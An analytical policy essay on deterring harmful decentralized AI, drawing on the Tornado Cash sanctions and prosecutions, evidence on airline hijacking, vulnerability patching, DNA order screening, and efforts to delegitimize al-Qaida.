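A government that cannot recall a file can still ban its use or prosecute its makers. American and Dutch authorities have tried both against Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody can change or switch off its central programs, which run on a blockchain.

### What ran by itself and what people ran

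Most people used Tornado Cash on Ethereum, a blockchain whose ledger is public. Anyone who knows a person's account address can see every payment to or from it. Someone who accepts a salary or a donation this way reveals a good deal about their finances to strangers, and a thief who moves stolen coins leaves a trail.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits so that an observer cannot tell whose money is whose. Its core is a set of smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. They accept deposits of fixed sizes and later let each depositor withdraw the same sum with no visible link between the deposit and the withdrawal. If 1,000 people have made identical deposits, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one a withdrawal belongs to, so the service protects each user better when more people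 use it.

Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and Roman Storm launched Tornado Cash in 2019. They gave up their power to alter its smart contracts in 2020, though other parts of the service still depended on people. After that, only a change to Ethereum itself could have altered the contracts, as Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study.

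| Part | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts | Held the deposits and released them | Nobody, after 2020 |
| Website | Gave ordinary users an easy way to reach the contracts | The founders |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for users in return for a fee | Independent operators |
| TORN, the governance token | Gave its holders votes on how the project developed | The holders, including the founders |

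In May 2023 an attacker took control of Tornado Cash's voting, and the price of its token, TORN, fell 40 percent before the attacker gave control back. Even with every vote, the attacker could not have rewritten the contracts that held the deposits.

### Sanctions on a program

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. Earlier that year, North Korean hackers had stolen more than $600 million from the blockchain project Ronin and sent stolen tokens to the mixer, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including at least $455 million stolen on North Korea's behalf, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*.

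The $7 billion is nearly everything that had ever passed through the mixer. *zkMixer* (2025), a paper proposing a mixer with built-in screening, reports that more than 25 percent of deposits were linked to illicit activity, so most deposits may well have been lawful. The sanctions could also catch people who had done nothing wrong. The same paper describes "dusting", in which someone sends strangers small sums from a sanctioned mixer to put them in breach of the law.

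The Treasury relied on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Six Ethereum users sued, arguing that the contracts were nobody's property. In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas sided with the Treasury. He treated Tornado Cash as an organization that had an interest in the contracts because they earned revenue for its token holders, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

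The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), the court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody can own or control programs that nobody can change or remove. The Texas judge had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also makes deals without a human present. The appeals judges answered that a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) recounts.

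On March 21, 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by such sanctions, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). It then argued that the lawsuit was moot. The users wanted a judgment barring it from reimposing the sanctions, and the Texas judge granted one in April.

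The appeals court's ruling was narrow. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out that the court did not decide whether the Treasury could have sanctioned Tornado Cash as an organization. The court also distinguished contracts that nobody can alter from those an operator can update or disconnect. People also remain easy to sanction. The Treasury blacklisted Semenov personally in 2023 and, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, kept him on the list when it removed the website and the contracts.

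### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues tracked the use of Tornado Cash on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023. After the sanctions announcement, average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72 percent. Tornado Cash's token, TORN, lost 60 percent of its market value within days, a bigger fall than an attacker caused the following year.

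The sanctions did not deter every user. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that deposited about $62.6 million between the day after the sanctions and October 1, an average of nearly $130,000 each.

In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) extended the data to June 2025 and to two other blockchains. They report that use fell by more than 90 percent on all three within a month. The Ethereum figure is probably too high, because they give the average before the sanctions as more than 3,800 deposits a week. At that rate users would have made over 500,000 deposits before August 2022, but they count only about 202,000 over the mixer's whole life. The 3,800 looks more like a peak than an average, so 72 percent is the safer figure for the fall on Ethereum.

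The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. The New York Fed study by Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools refilled after the first rush to withdraw, and that all but the one for the largest deposits ended up above their earlier average. That average is low because it includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were nearly empty. Still, the deposits and withdrawals that Cristodaro and colleagues list support the New York Fed's account. They leave about 148,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, in the pools in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions.

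Fewer people seem to have used Tornado Cash after it was sanctioned, but it still worked for those who did. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reported growing use two years into the sanctions. Lifting them made little immediate difference. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a partial recovery in their summary, but their weekly counts show no rebound in the three months after the delisting.

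Fear was only one reason for the decline. The main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked transactions involving the mixer, and major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings. These steps made Tornado Cash harder to use even for people who weren't afraid. Each departure also made the mixer less private for the remaining users, giving them a reason to leave. Neither study could show where the departing users went.

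The people who left were probably the easiest to deter. An American with a job and a bank account has a lot to lose by violating sanctions, while a North Korean hacker is already under sanctions. DL News has reported that criminal money makes up a growing share of the assets in Tornado Cash, as one would expect if the sanctions mainly drove away lawful users.

### One willing builder

Tornado Cash also needs other people to put its transactions on the blockchain. On Ethereum, builders bundle transactions into blocks, and proposers choose which block to add next. Either can leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues studied twelve large builders that together made about 79 percent of blocks.

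At first builders mostly kept including Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks containing them rose. After the Texas judge ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders stopped including them. Allowing for the upward trend, the share fell by about 18 percentage points, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Excluding the two builders who processed most of the mixer's transactions, the fall was 79 points. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that builders had been unsure whether the sanctions legally applied to them. A clear ruling deterred them where the announcement of sanctions had not. A higher court later overturned the ruling.

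The change was small for users, though, because one willing builder was enough to keep Tornado Cash running, if precariously. By late 2023 a single firm, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of all blocks, built nearly all the blocks that contained the mixer's transactions.

The two largest proposers, who added about 40 percent of blocks, kept accepting these blocks even though the fees were 15 to 23 percent lower on average. In their Liberty Street Economics article, Durfee and Lee infer that the proposers acted on principle. The evidence for that is weak, because a proposer chooses among the blocks available at one moment, and a block that pays less than the average may still be the best of them.

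### The cases against Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the American sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

In August 2023, American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They arrested Storm in the United States, but Semenov was abroad. On August 6, 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed-business conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. Prosecutors could try him again on those, and Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

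The prosecution's case rested on what the founders did after writing the code. They ran and paid for the website. They changed it to select only relayers that held TORN, a token the founders owned. This raised demand for TORN, and the founders made millions of dollars by selling theirs. They knew the Ronin thieves were using the service. They added a filter to the website to block sanctioned accounts, but prosecutors said they knew it was easy to get around.

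Storm's lawyers replied that he had never held or controlled anyone's money, could not have stopped the contracts, and had built a privacy tool with lawful uses. They argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to commit one, and that publishing code is speech protected by the First Amendment. American appeals courts have agreed since the late 1990s that computer code can be speech. But in 2001 the appeals court that covers New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does. Storm's judge likewise refused to dismiss the charges before trial, and held that a business can transmit money without controlling it.

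I doubt that the Dutch and American results differ only because of the evidence.

Dutch law allows a conviction for money laundering when someone knowingly accepted a considerable risk that the money came from crime. An American conspiracy charge requires an agreement to pursue the unlawful aim, which is harder to prove against someone who merely let the crime happen. The Dutch judges also held the founders responsible for designing a service without barriers against criminals, and did not accept its automatic operation as an excuse.

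American policy has since become more favorable to developers. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on against developers whose software is truly decentralized and never takes custody of users' money. A later administration could reverse that policy, so developers want the protection written into law.

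The main candidate is the Clarity Act, which would exempt some decentralized finance activities from certain regulatory requirements, according to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Such an exemption is narrower than immunity from a money-laundering charge. The Senate declined to take up the bill on September 15, 2026, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported. The vote was 49 to 50, and EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) described the bill as still pending in late October.

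### Authors, publishers and operators

In 2019, the Treasury's financial-crime office issued guidance that someone who supplies anonymizing software is not a money transmitter, but someone who uses it to run an anonymizing service is. Storm's conviction weakened this distinction but did not remove it, since the prosecution relied on the website, the relayers and the profits. If a government made some kinds of AI training or publication illegal, the same distinction would put three groups of people involved in decentralized AI in different legal positions.

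Programmers who write training software face the least legal risk. Someone who publishes a method for training over slow connections cannot control who uses it and usually does not know. Almost all users will be acting lawfully, and the programmer has a strong free speech defense. The risk would rise if the programmer adapted the software for a project they knew to be illegal, or took a share of that project's tokens.

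The Tornado Cash cases apply less clearly to people who publish a model's weights. Nobody can change or recall published weights, as with the Tornado Cash contracts, so a government that tried to blacklist the file itself would face the Fifth Circuit's objection. It could still sanction or prosecute the publisher. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. Weights are a list of numbers that no human reads for its meaning, and a judge could treat them as a machine that the government may regulate for what it does. The Dutch court's reasoning would worry a publisher most, because the court held the founders responsible for how others foreseeably used what they had released.

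Sanctions or a prosecution after an AI model's release would also achieve less than they did against Tornado Cash. Use of the mixer fell partly because a mixer provides little anonymity when few people use it, but a model works equally well however many users it has. A 72 percent fall in downloads might not deter the most dangerous users.

Operators of a coordinating server are the most exposed because they provide a continuing service, so they can receive a warning, learn what the project is for, and stop. The closest precedent is Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer whose customers kept control of their own coins while the company's server arranged the mixing. Its two founders pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and received prison sentences of five and four years. Because of the pleas, no jury decided whether arranging other people's transactions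 was enough to convict them. Courts have had less trouble with operators who handle the money themselves. In September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

These rules give an operator a reason to hand control to software that nobody can alter. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) highlights the Fifth Circuit's distinction between smart contracts that can be altered and those that cannot. An AI project would give up a lot for this protection, because software cannot yet make a coordinator's decisions. The government would also lose the one person it could bargain with.

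## Deterrence by denial

If a project hands control to software that nobody can alter, a government has no operator to threaten or bargain with. Deterrence by denial does not require one, because the government only has to protect the target. It knows where the target is, so the return address problem does not arise. A reinforced cockpit door, for example, affects every would-be hijacker, whatever his name, country or backers.

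### Kinds of denial

Sin lists three kinds of denial that researchers have applied to terrorism. Behavioral denial prevents a specific act, defensive denial strengthens the target, and mitigation (or resilience) reduces the impact of an attack that gets through. Against a plan to bomb a railway, a government could stop the plotters from buying explosives, search bags at the stations, and have surgeons ready and get the trains running again by the next morning. In the inequality, the first two lower *q*, the chance of success, and the third lowers *B*, the benefit.

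Military strategists divide the subject differently. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes four aims: eliminating an adversary's capabilities, paralyzing its operations, degrading its tactics, and reducing the strategic effect of whatever it achieves. The last is close to mitigation. Eliminating capabilities is only incapacitation unless it also discourages someone from rebuilding them.

Trager and Zagorcheva count a state's refusal to make concessions as deterrence by denial. A kidnapper who is sure the government will not pay has less to gain from taking a hostage, even if the kidnapping would be easy.

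### Why it can work on committed groups

Threats of punishment rely on fear, so they do little to deter people who are ready to die. According to a RAND study that Trager and Zagorcheva quote, denial works by making attacks seem hopeless. They acknowledge that a sufficiently motivated group may accept a small chance of success, but argue that motivation depends partly on what attacks achieve, so a state that makes attacks less rewarding weakens that motivation and makes its other threats more effective.

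Another reason to expect committed groups to care about the odds is that they have a limited number of trained people. Suppose a group values a successful attack at *B*, and one plan has a 20 percent chance of success, while using the same people elsewhere, perhaps against a softer target, has a 50 percent chance of achieving something equally valuable. The group is comparing 0.2 × *B* with 0.5 × *B*, so *B* cancels out, and the group drops the first plan however much it values success. The argument fails for a group that has no better use for its people.

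### Metal detectors and hijackers

It is easier to show that security measures foil attacks than to show that they discourage people from trying. Airline hijacking offers some of the best evidence because it was once common and American aviation authorities kept detailed records. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analyzed 826 attempts between 1947 and 1985.

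Hijackings of flights from American airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973. Between those years, Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, made hijacking a crime, and the United States tightened its screening of passengers. In January and February 1973, American airports installed metal detectors, the government required police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. These last three measures came too close together for Dugan and colleagues to separate, so they estimated a combined effect. They measured the time between successive attempts, allowing for the hijackers' purpose, recent successes and the year.

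| Hijacking attempts | Change in the rate after February 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −61% | Yes |
| From American airports | −80% | Yes |
| From other airports | −48% | Yes |
| Not terrorist | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | −47% | No |

Security checks caused part of this fall by stopping hijackers rather than discouraging them. The records count only hijackers who got past the security gate, so they would omit a man caught with a pistol at the metal detector. Dugan and colleagues do not try to separate the two effects.

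Other results suggest that potential hijackers were discouraged from trying. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in 1970, attempts to divert flights there fell by about a third, although the law did not make it physically harder to hijack a plane. That is deterrence by punishment rather than denial, but it shows that potential hijackers considered the consequences. The January 1972 order to tighten screening did not reduce attempts from American airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the metal detectors worked better because the public could see them.

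Hijacking attempts became more frequent after a run of successes, but not after a run of attempts when successes and failures were counted together. In an earlier study, Holden found that each successful American hijacking for ransom between 1968 and 1972 led to two more attempts on average, while failures led to none, so foiling some hijackers discourages others. At that rate, if more than half of attempts succeed, each leads to more than one other, and attempts multiply. If one in ten succeeds, each leads to only 0.2.

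Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones, though their data support a weaker conclusion. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings was large, but with only 123 cases the margin of error runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of about a sixth. They acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is only weak evidence that terrorists respond less to the measures.

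The difference may also reflect geography more than motive. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the 1973 measures started, and metal detectors reached other countries gradually. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings is almost the same as the fall in hijackings of all flights from foreign airports.

Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors reduced terrorist hijackings between 1968 and 1988, although some other kinds of attack increased. START's *Reducing the anticipated benefits or likelihood of success of an attack* (2012) reports this result and a review that found no support for the idea that fortifying embassies deters terrorism. Visible defenses seem to discourage some attackers, but it is unclear how much less they discourage terrorists.

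### Uncertainty about defenses

A defense's deterrent effect depends on how it fails as well as how often. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a defense with "open doors", which may deter nobody, from one that fails at random, which may deter a good deal.

Suppose a building has ten entrances and enough guards for seven. If the guards always stand at the same seven, a group that watches the building for a week will find the three unguarded entrances and can expect to get in every time. If the guards are reassigned at random each day, the group's chance is 30 percent however long it watches. The planners then have to send their people without knowing what they will meet, a kind of operational risk that even hardened terrorists dislike.

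Los Angeles International Airport randomly chooses where to put vehicle checkpoints and guard dogs. In 2012, START considered it plausible that visibly varying security measures deters attackers, but found no empirical evidence that it does. This is unsurprising, since nobody records the plots that a moving checkpoint discouraged.

### Inputs and payoffs

In AI, governments can deny access to the inputs needed to build a dangerous model, which is the purpose of controls on chips and cloud services and of efforts to detect training runs. They can also deny the payoff from misusing a model, by making the attacks it helps with less likely to succeed or less harmful.

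Denying inputs affects everyone who wants to train a large model, most of whom mean no harm, and it stops working once somebody publishes the weights. Denying attackers the payoff remains possible after publication, does not require a government to know who has the model or where it came from, and places no burden on developers. But defenders have to anticipate every serious kind of attack and have defenses in place for each.

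### Whether patching keeps pace

This contest is most advanced in software, because AI models are good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch the flaws first. Many scholars doubt that deterrence can work in cyberspace at all, but Borghard and Lonergan (2023) argue in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* that some of this skepticism is misplaced. Whether denial works against people with AI models depends largely on how quickly defenders patch the flaws.

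The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, but because the total has doubled, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as in 2025.

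Large companies can fix flaws at this pace. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects seem to be falling behind. VulnCheck counted the AI-found flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger doesn't record. Even so, a fix rate of about 4 percent suggests that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them.

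A patch also protects only those who install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then search the internet for machines still running the old one. Those machines are open doors in Davis and Jenkins's sense. The attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the software as often as he likes, whereas a hijacker could only find out at the airport whether his plan worked. Software attackers therefore face less of the uncertainty that makes planners cautious. Automatic updates probably deter them more than finding further flaws does, at least until the backlog shrinks.

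### DNA orders and outbreaks

Someone who used a model's advice to make a dangerous virus would usually need DNA, which companies manufacture to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if it finds a match. Screening can fail when a buyer splits an order among several companies, makes the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory, or uses software to design a protein that does similar damage but has an unfamiliar sequence.

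Davis and Jenkins's distinction also shows why it matters that every company screens. Suppose nine companies out of ten catch every dangerous order and the tenth does not check. A buyer who knows this can go to the tenth and succeed every time. Now suppose all ten check, but each catches only 70 percent of dangerous orders. A buyer who needs three separate orders to get through has about a 3 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and each failure may alert the police. The second system catches a smaller share of orders placed at random but is much more likely to deter. A modest legal duty on every supplier may therefore deter more effectively than excellent voluntary screening by most of them.

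Outbreak response limits the harm from attacks that screening misses. It includes monitoring for unusual infections, rapid tests, mask stockpiles, and the ability to produce a vaccine quickly. Early action matters greatly because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a response that starts twelve days sooner faces an outbreak one eighth the size. An attacker who hoped to kill millions would then have reason to expect far fewer deaths.

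It is unknown whether the expectation of limited damage deters anyone. Davis and Jenkins thought that terrorists can expect to gain less from attacking a country that visibly recovers, but START found no empirical evidence that limiting the damage deters. Some attackers would also be satisfied with the panic that a small outbreak causes.

Davis and Jenkins also suggested warning people in the Middle East that a disease released in the United States would reach their own countries, where poor medical services would leave them more vulnerable. Better medical care everywhere would weaken that fear but also reduce the harm an attack could do. This trade-off seems worthwhile, because the fear would not restrain an attacker who did not care who died, and better care would also save lives in natural epidemics.

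That second benefit is the better argument for spending the money. Jackson (2008), in *Consequence Prevention*, favors combinations of protective measures that perform well across many possible threats, because attackers change their methods and governments often fail to predict them. Outbreak response does well by this standard because it is useful whether a pathogen was made with help from an open-weight model, came from a state laboratory or spread from animals.

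### People who want to build the model

Denying a benefit discourages only people who want it. Many people in decentralized AI projects have other goals, such as solving a hard technical problem, being admired for it, or putting a powerful model beyond the control of large companies.

In the inequality, the benefit then has two parts. Let *V* be the value of building and publishing the model and *E* the value of some further effect on the world, with separate chances of success. The actor refrains when

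*p* × *C* > *q*₁ × *V* + *q*₂ × *E*

Suppose the chance of publishing is 80 percent and the chance of the further effect is 20 percent. An enthusiast who values publishing (*V*) at 50 and the further effect (*E*) at 5 expects a benefit of 41. If better defenses halve the chance of the further effect, the benefit falls to 40.5, which is too small a drop to change the enthusiast's decision. An attacker who values publishing at 5 and the further effect at 50 sees his expected benefit fall from 14 to 9, which could be enough to stop him.

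Dugan and colleagues note in their study of hijackings that a terrorist may regard an attempt as a success if it draws attention to his cause, even if he dies in it, and that getting past security might be enough. An enthusiast who publishes an AI model succeeds even more clearly, because the upload completes everything they set out to do.

Failing to deter an enthusiast from publishing a model matters less when the danger is misuse. He does not intend the harm, so the defenses need to discourage only the people who download the model to cause it. The defenses might, however, make him more willing to publish. If he had held back because he worried about what others would do with the model, news that hospitals and power companies had secured their systems would remove a reason for restraint.

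A government can discourage the enthusiast himself only by lowering *q*₁, the chance that the project finishes and publishes. Contributors who expect a run to collapse for lack of chips may not join, much as a plotter may not begin a plot that will probably fail. But they have little reason to expect a collapse if the project fits on hardware they already own. Contributors who join for the sake of building may find even a failed run worthwhile.

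## Deterrence by delegitimization

Deterrence by delegitimization discourages an act by attacking the beliefs that justify it, and with them the support the actor gets from people who share them. For example, an enthusiast who publishes a model to win the admiration of other developers gains little if they think publishing it was shameful.

### The story a group needs

The political scientist Alex Wilner named the idea in a 2011 article, *Deterring the Undeterrable*, which Sin treats as the start of this branch of the literature. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, had already argued that terrorist groups value things that bombing cannot destroy, such as religious standing, and that the communities around them can take these away. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, describe an overarching story that lets al-Qaida recruit fighters and supporters, and propose attacking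 the beliefs behind that story.

Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the Shadows*, explains how Osama bin Laden justified his war. He presented it as the defense of Muslims everywhere against American attack. He accepted that Islam forbids killing civilians, so he needed reasons to make an exception for Americans. He argued that Americans had elected and paid for a government that killed Muslims, that America killed Muslim civilians and deserved the same in return, and that the civilians who died on September 11 were not the real targets.

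None of these reasons applies to bombing an Iraqi market. The shoppers had not voted for an American president, retaliation against America does not justify killing its supposed victims, and a bomb set off where there are no soldiers must be aimed at civilians. Much of what bin Laden's followers did therefore violated his own rules.

A group that loses its legitimacy can also lose supporters and cohesion. In the 1990s the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria declared that the whole population had abandoned Islam, and massacred villagers. The editors of its London newsletter, who included some of the best-known jihadist writers in Europe, denounced the group and closed the newsletter in 1997. Brahimi cites the French scholar Gilles Kepel, who considers the declaration one of the two events that ended organized jihad in Algeria.

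### Whether it counts as deterrence

Persuasion, propaganda and delegitimization often use the same words but can affect the listener differently. Persuasion works when a militant comes to believe that bombing a market is wrong. Delegitimization deters him when he still thinks it is right but holds back because his supporters would desert him. Propaganda is any message designed to serve the sender, and it may persuade, deter or do neither.

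Some of Wilner's proposals are not deterrence by this test. According to *Deterring rational fanatics* (Blount-Hill, 2016), a review of Wilner's later book, he also wants governments to publicize the hardships of life as a terrorist and the hypocrisy of leaders who live comfortably. This publicity may put off recruits, but it doesn't threaten a group with anything it could avoid by behaving better.

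Losing approval can be a penalty, and an actor can avoid it by refraining, so delegitimization meets most of Trager and Zagorcheva's definition of deterrence. But the definition also requires that the deterrer sometimes impose the penalty itself, and a government cannot withdraw the respect of a militant's neighbors. Neighbors, clerics, relatives and former comrades can withdraw their own respect, which makes them the deterrers. A government that encourages them is closer to practicing indirect deterrence, except that it has to win them over and cannot threaten them.

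Deterrence by delegitimization avoids the return address problem, because people can despise an organization without knowing where it is. Terrorists are also likely to be identified as responsible, since they usually claim their attacks. But this deterrence works only if a group cares about the people who disapprove, and the people whose approval it wants may not favor restraint. Wilner recounts a report by George Tenet, the former CIA director, that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's deputy leader, called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003. Zawahiri apparently feared that it would look feeble after September 11.

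### Zawahiri's letter and the Amman bombings

The clearest evidence that al-Qaida's leaders feared losing support is a 2005 letter from Zawahiri to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaida in Iraq, who was bombing Shia mosques and beheading hostages. Zawahiri despised the Shia too, but he told Zarqawi that ordinary Muslims would never accept the killing of Shia civilians, however he explained it. He warned that without popular support, the movement "would be crushed in the shadows."

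Zawahiri's 2005 letter to Zarqawi is a good example of deterrence as opposed to persuasion. Zawahiri had not changed his mind about the Shia, but he wanted the attacks on them to stop because he feared they would reduce Muslim support for al-Qaeda. Zarqawi, who controlled the attacks, largely ignored the letter.

On November 9, 2005, Zarqawi's suicide bombers attacked three hotels in Amman, the capital of his native Jordan, killing about 60 people, including guests at a wedding. Thousands of Jordanians marched, some chanting "Death to Zarqawi", and his family bought newspaper advertisements to disown him. Within days Zarqawi insisted that he had not meant to target Muslim civilians. Wilner regards such excuses as a sign that a norm exists, because people do not make excuses for conduct they think their audience accepts.

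Opinion polls show how far al-Qaida's standing fell. The Pew Research Center asked people in several countries whether they had confidence in bin Laden to do the right thing in world affairs. Horowitz (2009), who worked on the surveys, gives the figures for 2003 and 2009, and WorldPublicOpinion's *Large and Growing Numbers of Muslims Reject Terrorism, Bin Laden* (2006) gives those in between. Some figures cover all adults and others only Muslims, which changes the results by a point or so.

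| Confidence in bin Laden | 2003 | 2005 | 2006 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 56% | 60% | 24% | 28% |
| Indonesia | 59% | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| Pakistan | 46% | 51% | 38% | 18% |
| Nigeria (Muslims) | 44% | – | 61% | 54% |

The 2005 survey took place before the Amman bombings. Over the following year confidence fell by 36 points in Jordan, compared with 2 in Indonesia and 13 in Pakistan, where another polling organization found no change. The share of Jordanians who thought attacks on civilians were often or sometimes justified fell from 57 to 29 percent. Some Jordanians may have become more careful about what they told a pollster, but the bombings probably caused most of the fall.

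Support for bin Laden fell elsewhere for other reasons. It had dropped by 24 points in Indonesia before the Amman attacks, after a group with ties to al-Qaida carried out bombings in the country. The 2003 survey also came soon after the American invasion of Iraq, when anger at the United States may have raised bin Laden's ratings, so part of the later decline may reflect a high starting point.

It is much harder to show that this loss of approval restrained anyone. In December 2005 one of bin Laden's aides, Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, sent Zarqawi a second letter, ordering him to stop alienating people and scolding him for bombing Amman without permission. Two months later bombers destroyed the dome of a revered Shia shrine in Samarra, an attack generally blamed on Zarqawi's group, and Iraq slid into sectarian war. Bin Laden did not publicly admit mistakes in Iraq until October 2007.

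By then Sunni tribes had turned on al-Qaeda in Iraq and driven out hundreds of its fighters. Brahimi attributes the revolt to disgust at the killing. But the United States had also sent about 30,000 more troops and was paying tens of thousands of Sunnis to fight on its side. The group had also been murdering tribal leaders and competing with them for smuggling income. The tribes might have rebelled for these reasons alone.

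The Islamic State, which grew out of Zarqawi's organization, drew a different conclusion from Zawahiri's. The American Interest (2015) describes how the group set videos of its atrocities to music and welcomed new enemies. It could do without the approval of most Muslims because it needed only some tens of thousands of recruits from around the world, and the videos appealed to them. Once it held cities, it could also take by force the shelter and money that a hidden group has to ask for.

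### The recantation of Dr Fadl

Sayyed Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian known as Dr Fadl, was one of the main sources of religious arguments for jihadist violence. He had belonged to Egyptian Islamic Jihad with Zawahiri, and al-Qaida's training camps in Afghanistan used his books. In late 2007, while in an Egyptian prison, he published a treatise against the kind of war he had helped justify.

He argued mainly on practical grounds that the fighters were too weak to win, that they could not tell combatants from bystanders, and that popular revolts had never overthrown a government in Egypt. He concluded that fighting in those conditions did more harm than good and that Islamic law did not require it. A reader could accept all this without giving up jihad in principle, which made the book harder for militants to dismiss than an attack on their faith.

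Zawahiri evidently thought the book could hurt him, because he wrote a 188-page reply. He claimed that Egypt's security services had written the book, and asked sarcastically whether Egyptian prison cells now had fax machines. Wright (2008) concedes in *The Heretic* that the services may have been involved in the book. But so many leaders of Egyptian Islamic Jihad endorsed it that Wright thought the organization was dead.

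The group had largely stopped fighting in Egypt years earlier, after mass arrests, and many who endorsed Fadl's treatise were prisoners who hoped to be released. The treatise may have given defeated men a respectable reason to accept their defeat. That is useful because it makes them less likely to resume fighting, but the case does not show that criticism can stop a group that is still winning. Gerges, a historian of jihadism, attributes al-Qaida's decline mainly to its expulsion from Afghanistan and the arrests that followed.

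### Why a hostile government is a poor messenger

Fadl's critics attacked his independence before his reasoning. Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, a study for the US Army War College, concludes from this that Washington should not openly promote such recantations, because they carry weight only if they look free of outside interests. Kamolnick advises American officials to study the debates, and to address the policies that Muslims resent before trying to join them.

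Polls showed that as Jordanians turned against bin Laden, the share with an unfavorable view of the United States rose from 80 to 85 percent. They condemned Zarqawi for their own reasons, not because they had come to agree with the United States, and an American campaign to take credit would probably have helped him.

A hostile government has little approval to withdraw from a militant group. Condemnation deters an attack only through the cost the attack adds, (*p* − *r*) × *C*, where *C* is the cost of losing support, *p* is the chance of losing it if the group carries out the attack, and *r* is the chance of losing it if the group holds back. Suppose a militant leader rates the loss of his supporters at 60 and thinks he would have a 90 percent chance of losing them if he bombed a wedding. If the critics who influence his supporters condemn everything he does, he may put the chance at 80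 percent even if he attacks only soldiers, so the added cost of bombing the wedding is 6. If they accept attacks on soldiers, he may put that chance at 10 percent, and the added cost is 48.

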